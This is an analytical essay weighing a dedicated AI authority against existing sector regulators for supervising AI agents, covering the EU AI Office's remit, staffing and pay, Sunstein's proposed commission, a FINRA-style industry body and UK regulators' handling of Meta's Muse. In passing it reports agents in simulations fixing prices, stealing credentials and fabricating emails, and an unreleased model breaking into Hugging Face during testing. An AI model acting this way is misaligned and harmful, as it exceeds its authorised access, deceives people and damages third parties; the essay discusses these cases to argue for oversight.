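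## Who should hold these powers: a dedicated authority or existing regulators

Disclosure duties and audits need a public body with the legal authority and staff to enforce them. If a firm in the EU lost €4,800 to a forged invoice, several authorities could claim part of the case. A national AI authority would normally supervise the agent, and the Commission's AI Office would supervise the model underneath it. A financial supervisor oversees the bank, and a data-protection authority could ask what the agent had read in the mailbox. None of them is clearly responsible for the accounting software as a tool that agents use.

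### The argument for pooling the powers

A dedicated authority is a public body whose main task is to supervise AI. The argument for creating one has three premises:

1. Agents cross the boundaries between regulated sectors.
2. No existing regulator sees the whole sequence of an agent's actions.
3. Few people can test agents well, and many regulators need them.

The conclusion is that one body should hold the powers to demand disclosure and carry out audits.

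AI agents work across sectors. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the UK on 24 November 2026, can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online, according to Seers's *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*. That day the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law, made statements about such products. They work with the communications regulator, Ofcom, in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In March the forum published a paper on agents that had fixed prices, stolen other users' credentials and fabricated emails in simulations, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The CMA handles price-fixing, while stolen credentials would often concern the ICO.

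Like AI agents, a supermarket chain operates across sectors. It may sell food, insurance and phone contracts under the rules of several regulators, and no single regulator covers all of them. The fact that agents cross sectors therefore shows that regulators must cooperate over them, but it doesn't show that regulators should merge their powers.

The second premise is also currently true. A bank's supervisor would see an ordinary payment, and the ICO might see only the mailbox. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) says a DRCF report on consumers and AI found that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved, and that some of the people the DRCF consulted wanted traceable logs of agents' actions. A new authority would not see the whole sequence either unless a law let it demand records from tool suppliers. With such a law, existing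 regulators could reconstruct the sequence by sharing what they collect. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting with a modest version of this, in which the AI Office or another central body would gather the information that companies already report under the AI Act.

The AI Office's own hiring is strong evidence for the third premise. Even so, scarce experts could work in a shared laboratory that tests agents for every regulator. The UK already has a similar government body, the AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced models but does not regulate anyone.

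The argument for a dedicated authority also depends on the premise that some dangerous behaviour has no regulator at all. The best example is a developer's unreleased model that breaks into another company's systems during a test. Sharing records does not help if no authority has the power to act on them.

### Which invoice agents the AI Office supervises

The AI Office is the closest existing body to a dedicated authority. Since the 2026 amendments, it has had exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. The second is systems within a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one the EU has designated for having at least 45 million users there.

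| Version of the invoice agent | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A start-up builds it on another company's model | National authority |
| The model's developer, or another company in its group, builds it | AI Office |
| A very large online platform makes it part of its service | AI Office, whoever made the model |
| A bank develops both the model and the agent, which also scores consumers' credit | National financial supervisor |
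| The firm assembles its own agent from a downloaded model | National authority |

Which authority supervises an agent thus depends mainly on who made the model. Two invoice agents with the same tools, permissions and vulnerability to forged emails could fall under different authorities. This has some logic for a rule meant to use scarce expertise well, because an inspector who already knows a company's model has less to learn about that company's agent. But it does little for the start-up's customers, because their agent is no safer than the other one.

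The division can also split oversight of a single payment between two authorities. The AI Office's exclusive remit covers the provider but not the firm that uses the agent, unless the two are the same company or belong to the same group. If a model developer's own agent paid the fraudster, the AI Office could examine how the agent handled the email, while a national authority would oversee whatever duties the firm had when it granted the permissions.

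Even where one provider makes both model and system, the law leaves several kinds of system with national authorities:

- systems related to products that have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems provided by police and border authorities, and high-risk systems connected with financial institutions' services
- systems for the administration of justice

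According to a European Parliament summary, national authorities should keep responsibility in certain cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervision. An agent that runs part of a power grid therefore stays under a national authority. The EU's lawmakers have accepted much of the argument for sector regulators while building a central regulator.

National authorities can ask for documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), but they may not know much about the underlying model. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks that information, the AI Office must send it whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. This arrangement is sensible, but the invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so its supervisor could not use it.

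### The AI Office's independence, money and staff

The AI Office has little formal independence. The AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission, which also negotiates trade and promotes European industry. Some of the office's units, such as "AI for Societal Good", work on promoting AI. During a trade dispute, the Commission might be too hesitant or too keen to fine an American developer. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, which protects companies from excessive penalties, but it cannot make the AI Office open a case.

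The AI Office is funded from the EU budget. When it finds that a company has broken the rules, it can recover the full cost of that enforcement from the company. Fines go into the general budget, so the AI Office gains no money by imposing larger ones. The cost-recovery rule doesn't cover routine supervision of companies that comply, so the work that might prevent an incident depends on the Commission's budget.

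In September 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, put the number of staff at more than 140 in a 2026 parliamentary reply, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

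Most of these people do not inspect anything. Virkkunen counted more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, while The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 in July. The two counts may not cover the same staff. By August, the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across both in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

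That is below most recommendations. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice proposed 100 people for the safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain calling for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 posts for its national authority, more than the AI Office's two enforcement units had a year later. Brussels and the member states are competing for the same few specialists, so German hiring may make it harder for the AI Office to recruit.

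Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for technical roles, using official pay scales, careers pages and salary websites. Their figures are older than the 2026 headcounts, and the EU scale dates from 2024.

| Employer | Base pay, in US dollars |
|---|---|
| AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

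EU officials pay an EU tax in place of national income tax, and many receive an allowance for living abroad, so the difference in take-home pay is probably smaller than the difference in salaries. Even so, a specialist seems unlikely to choose Brussels over London for the money. The AI Office also hires slowly, partly because of the Commission's rules and the pressure to balance nationalities. It has still hired some people, including 27 technology specialists from two recruitment rounds in 2024.

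Gardhouse and colleagues infer that the AI Office has too few staff by comparing it with METR, which had 30 staff when they wrote. METR concentrates on the risks of advanced agents, while the AI Office has far more to cover. The inference is reasonable, but METR's investigation of the July attack suggests that headcount matters less than access, since it needed only three people and six days at OpenAI.

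The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The AI Office has been able to compel access since 2 August. Testing also requires a lot of computing power. The UK institute has priority on national supercomputers, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get the computing power it needs.

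Even a well-staffed authority can learn of an incident only after it becomes public. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, said of the attack on Hugging Face that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

### Sunstein's commission

The United States has no federal regulator dedicated to AI. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein proposes one in 16 short notes, which he calls preliminary and tentative. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama.

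Sunstein's commission would have a chair and perhaps five members, because a group deliberates more than a single head and brings in more points of view. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules and impose civil penalties, and courts could review the rules and penalties. The law might require it to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules. It might also have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, with a classified version if necessary. Sunstein is unsure whether it should license AI companies or take its funding from them. Company funding would keep it out of the annual federal budget negotiations, but would make it depend on the firms it supervised unless the law fixed the fee.

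The commission could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. An order to stop OpenAI's tests in early July could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But the 27 June warning went to OpenAI's staff, and no one outside the company knew of it. An emergency power therefore needs a duty to report warning signs quickly, before anyone is harmed.

Sunstein refers to "AI companies" without defining the term. The maker of the invoice firm's accounting software might not count as one, in which case the commission would have the same blind spot as the AI Office.

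The larger difficulty is constitutional. Congress traditionally made an agency independent by letting the president dismiss its members only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. Sunstein writes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected this arrangement, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few other bodies. He favours independence in principle, because it would reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to grant it. As a substitute, the president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, but nobody could enforce that promise and it would not commit later presidents.

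A five-member commission is much weaker if the president can dismiss its members at will. It would still have to follow the federal rules for agencies, which normally require it to publish a draft rule, take comments and give reasons that a court could examine. A president who replaced all the members in a day therefore could not repeal a rule that quickly.

### An agency for more than AI

Ramzanali and Lenhart want an expert agency with a wider remit. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect data from surveillance and theft, and prepare for future technology. They argue that the US has accumulated "regulatory debt" by relying on laws written for other purposes, much as programmers keep building on messy code until they can no longer make progress.

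Privacy law is their main example. In 1973 a government committee recommended general principles for handling personal records, such as letting people see and correct what an organisation holds about them. Congress wrote the principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, which applied only to federal agencies. Narrow laws followed, often after a scandal. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, for instance, after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's video rental history.

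One advantage of the wider remit is that it would cover the services agents rely on. An invoice agent, for example, depends on a mail service, a cloud company and accounting software, and a law covering only a few AI developers would leave these out. But an agency responsible for competition, privacy and AI safety would overlap with the Federal Trade Commission and others, and it might spend its first years on disputes unrelated to agents. It would also face the same constitutional limit as Sunstein's commission. The argument about regulatory debt does not require one agency to do all of this, since Congress could pass a general privacy law and leave its enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission.

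### Hassabis's industry body

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea.

FINRA is funded mainly by fees from the firms it oversees, and it does not have to follow government pay scales. An AI body modeled on FINRA could offer salaries much closer to METR's than to the AI Office's, and engineers who build agents could write its rules.

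Critics object that FINRA works only because of the laws and federal oversight that support it. As Ramzanali and Lenhart explain, it enforces securities laws that Congress passed, as well as the industry's own standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees and approves its work. Federal courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, concludes that self-regulation can be a small part of a wider system but cannot replace it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the commission's oversight, and expects an AI version without such an agency overseeing it to do worse.

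These criticisms seem right about an industry body acting alone. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so they cannot escape its rules by resigning. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave. And if only the large laboratories belonged, nobody would supervise the twelve-person IT company with administrator access to 60 clients. A statutory regulator could still use an industry body to write technical tests, which it could probably revise faster than a government agency could.

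Even this proposal has opponents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Because this account is secondhand, it is better evidence of his position than of his reasons. Meta has also refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

The White House has opposed licensing, one of the powers a regulator might have. Its June 2026 executive order asked developers for voluntary early access to their top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An agency that only investigated and published reports would not conflict with that order.

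### Control over releases without a regulator

In practice, the executive branch controlled releases that month. Citing national security, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation". According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Meyer and Sitaraman criticize it as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an agency's ordinary rules. A developer that wants to avoid the next suspension cannot look up what the government requires. Its competitors cannot tell whether they would get the same treatment, and the public cannot judge whether a model became safer during the talks or the company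 just negotiated well.

The informal approach let officials restrict the models quickly, without waiting for a new law. An agency that had to consult before acting might have taken months. Sunstein's emergency orders would keep most of that speed while giving the company a written order that it could probably challenge in court.

Export controls are also a poor tool for supervising agents. They can keep a model from customers, but they do not help an official find out why an agent changed a supplier's bank details. Informal pressure might continue inside any new commission, because the president could dismiss its members. A commissioner who expected to be fired over a decision could face the same kind of pressure as a company that receives a call from the White House.

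### The case for existing regulators

The rival view is that existing regulators have the powers they need and know the businesses they supervise. The UK takes this approach. Ministers have asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*.

On 30 October 2026 the four DRCF regulators issued a joint statement on personal AI agents. They welcomed agents that shop or deal with businesses for people, but warned of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They hold that existing duties apply. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, they added that they expect firms to contact them early, meet the rules before launch and check later product changes against the same rules (Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation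 Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes the letter).

The strongest argument in this case is that much sector law already applies according to what a business does. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending. If an update lets it recommend loans, its provider may become a credit broker and need the FCA's authorisation. The assistant's general purpose has not changed, so rules based on purposes fixed in advance might miss the update. Financial law catches it because the FCA looks at the activities the assistant performs, even if the company is called a technology provider.

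Consumer law works similarly. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*, the CMA holds a business responsible for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Existing regulators can also act quickly, as the launch of Muse showed. Unlike the American version, the UK version cannot see users' bank balances, investments or mortgages. Meta says it will connect the agent to British banking services only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said Meta had made its terms fairer after a few weeks of talks, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The ICO got Meta to agree voluntarily to report to it as the product develops. This required no new law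 from Parliament, whereas the AI Office launched in 2024 and did not receive its main enforcement powers until August 2026.

The ICO has also looked beyond products on sale. In October it announced that it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents, after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. It also said that ten developers of large models had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data after it scrutinised them. The ICO is beginning to set expectations for individual agents too. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that the ICO suggests organisations register each agent to an owner, with a defined purpose and permissions. The ICO is doing all this under data-protection law that has no special provisions for agents.

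Opponents of a new authority also expect industry to influence it too easily. A single regulator is an easier target for lobbying than four, and one that supervises only a handful of developers may come to share their views, particularly if its experts hope to work for them later. Critics raised a similar concern in the EU as drafters were finishing the code of practice, complaining that several American developers had enjoyed privileged access and too much influence over the text. Existing regulators are also open to influence. The British government has told them to give priority to growth, and a large company can put pressure on any of them by promising to invest.

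Another layer of rules might hurt small firms most. If registration and an annual audit cost €50,000, a large laboratory could easily afford it, but the twelve-person IT company might stop offering agents at all. Limiting the remit to large developers would avoid this but leave the IT company's agent unsupervised. As a partial remedy, the EU lets the AI Office set up a "sandbox" where companies develop AI under supervision, with priority for smaller firms, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

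New rules may be out of date by the time they take effect. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, ruled out AI-specific rules in December 2025 because the technology changes "every three to six months", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services*. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against a new body, because a regulator with permanent technical staff could probably keep up more easily.

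### What the British approach leaves out

Meta agreed to report to the ICO voluntarily. A company with less to lose in the UK might refuse, and the ICO would then have to rely on its formal powers over personal data.

Regulators also admit that the law is unclear in places. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) writes for the ICO that agents raise new questions, such as about security when an agent's access to data keeps changing. The ICO will publish its guidance in spring 2027, several months after Muse reached British users. It has also told the government that the way developers train large models is technically hard to reconcile with data-protection law, a problem that a regulator cannot fix by interpreting the law.

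How well the British system would handle the forged invoice depends partly on who sends the payment. The CMA's consumer rules would not help, because the victim is a business and its own agent made the mistake. The FCA may have a better claim to jurisdiction, since an agent that starts bank transfers might be providing a payment service, which would bring its provider under rules about authorisation and security. But if the agent only prepared the payment and the accounting software's licensed partner sent it, the FCA would probably supervise the partner and not the agent.

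The twelve-person IT company is harder to assign to a regulator. If its agent deleted a dentist's patient records, the ICO could investigate, because losing personal data can be a security breach. If the agent deleted a shop's stock list, it is hard to name a regulator with an interest. Similarly, the ICO can ask what happened to personal data in the July attack, but it would have little to investigate if only private code was stolen. The AI Security Institute could analyse the attack but has no power to punish anyone for it.

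### Shared testing, separate enforcement

Much of the disagreement disappears if different bodies can handle testing and enforcement. A law could give one technical body the power to test agents and to demand records from any company in the chain, including tool suppliers. The FCA or its counterparts would then judge the results under their own rules. For the invoice agent, the technical body would send the forged emails and collect the accounting software's history, and the financial regulator would decide whether the safeguards were good enough for a payment service.

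Separating the two has another advantage. The ICO's October enquiries included the AI Security Institute, which runs its own tests. If the institute were also the national AI regulator, it would sometimes have to investigate itself.

The risk is that each body waits for the other, causing delay. The EU's version gives the AI Office up to four months just to say whether it will act on a national authority's request. In that time, a faulty agent could pay thousands of invoices. A shared laboratory would need much shorter deadlines and the right to order a temporary halt to an agent's payments.

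It would also need enforcement powers over cases that no sector regulator covers, which would make it a smaller version of a dedicated authority. The case for giving it these powers is strongest for the conduct of large developers before release, where there are few companies, the tests are difficult and no sector regulator has relevant experience. The case is much weaker for an agent that recommends loans, since the FCA already understands loans and can borrow an expert on agents.
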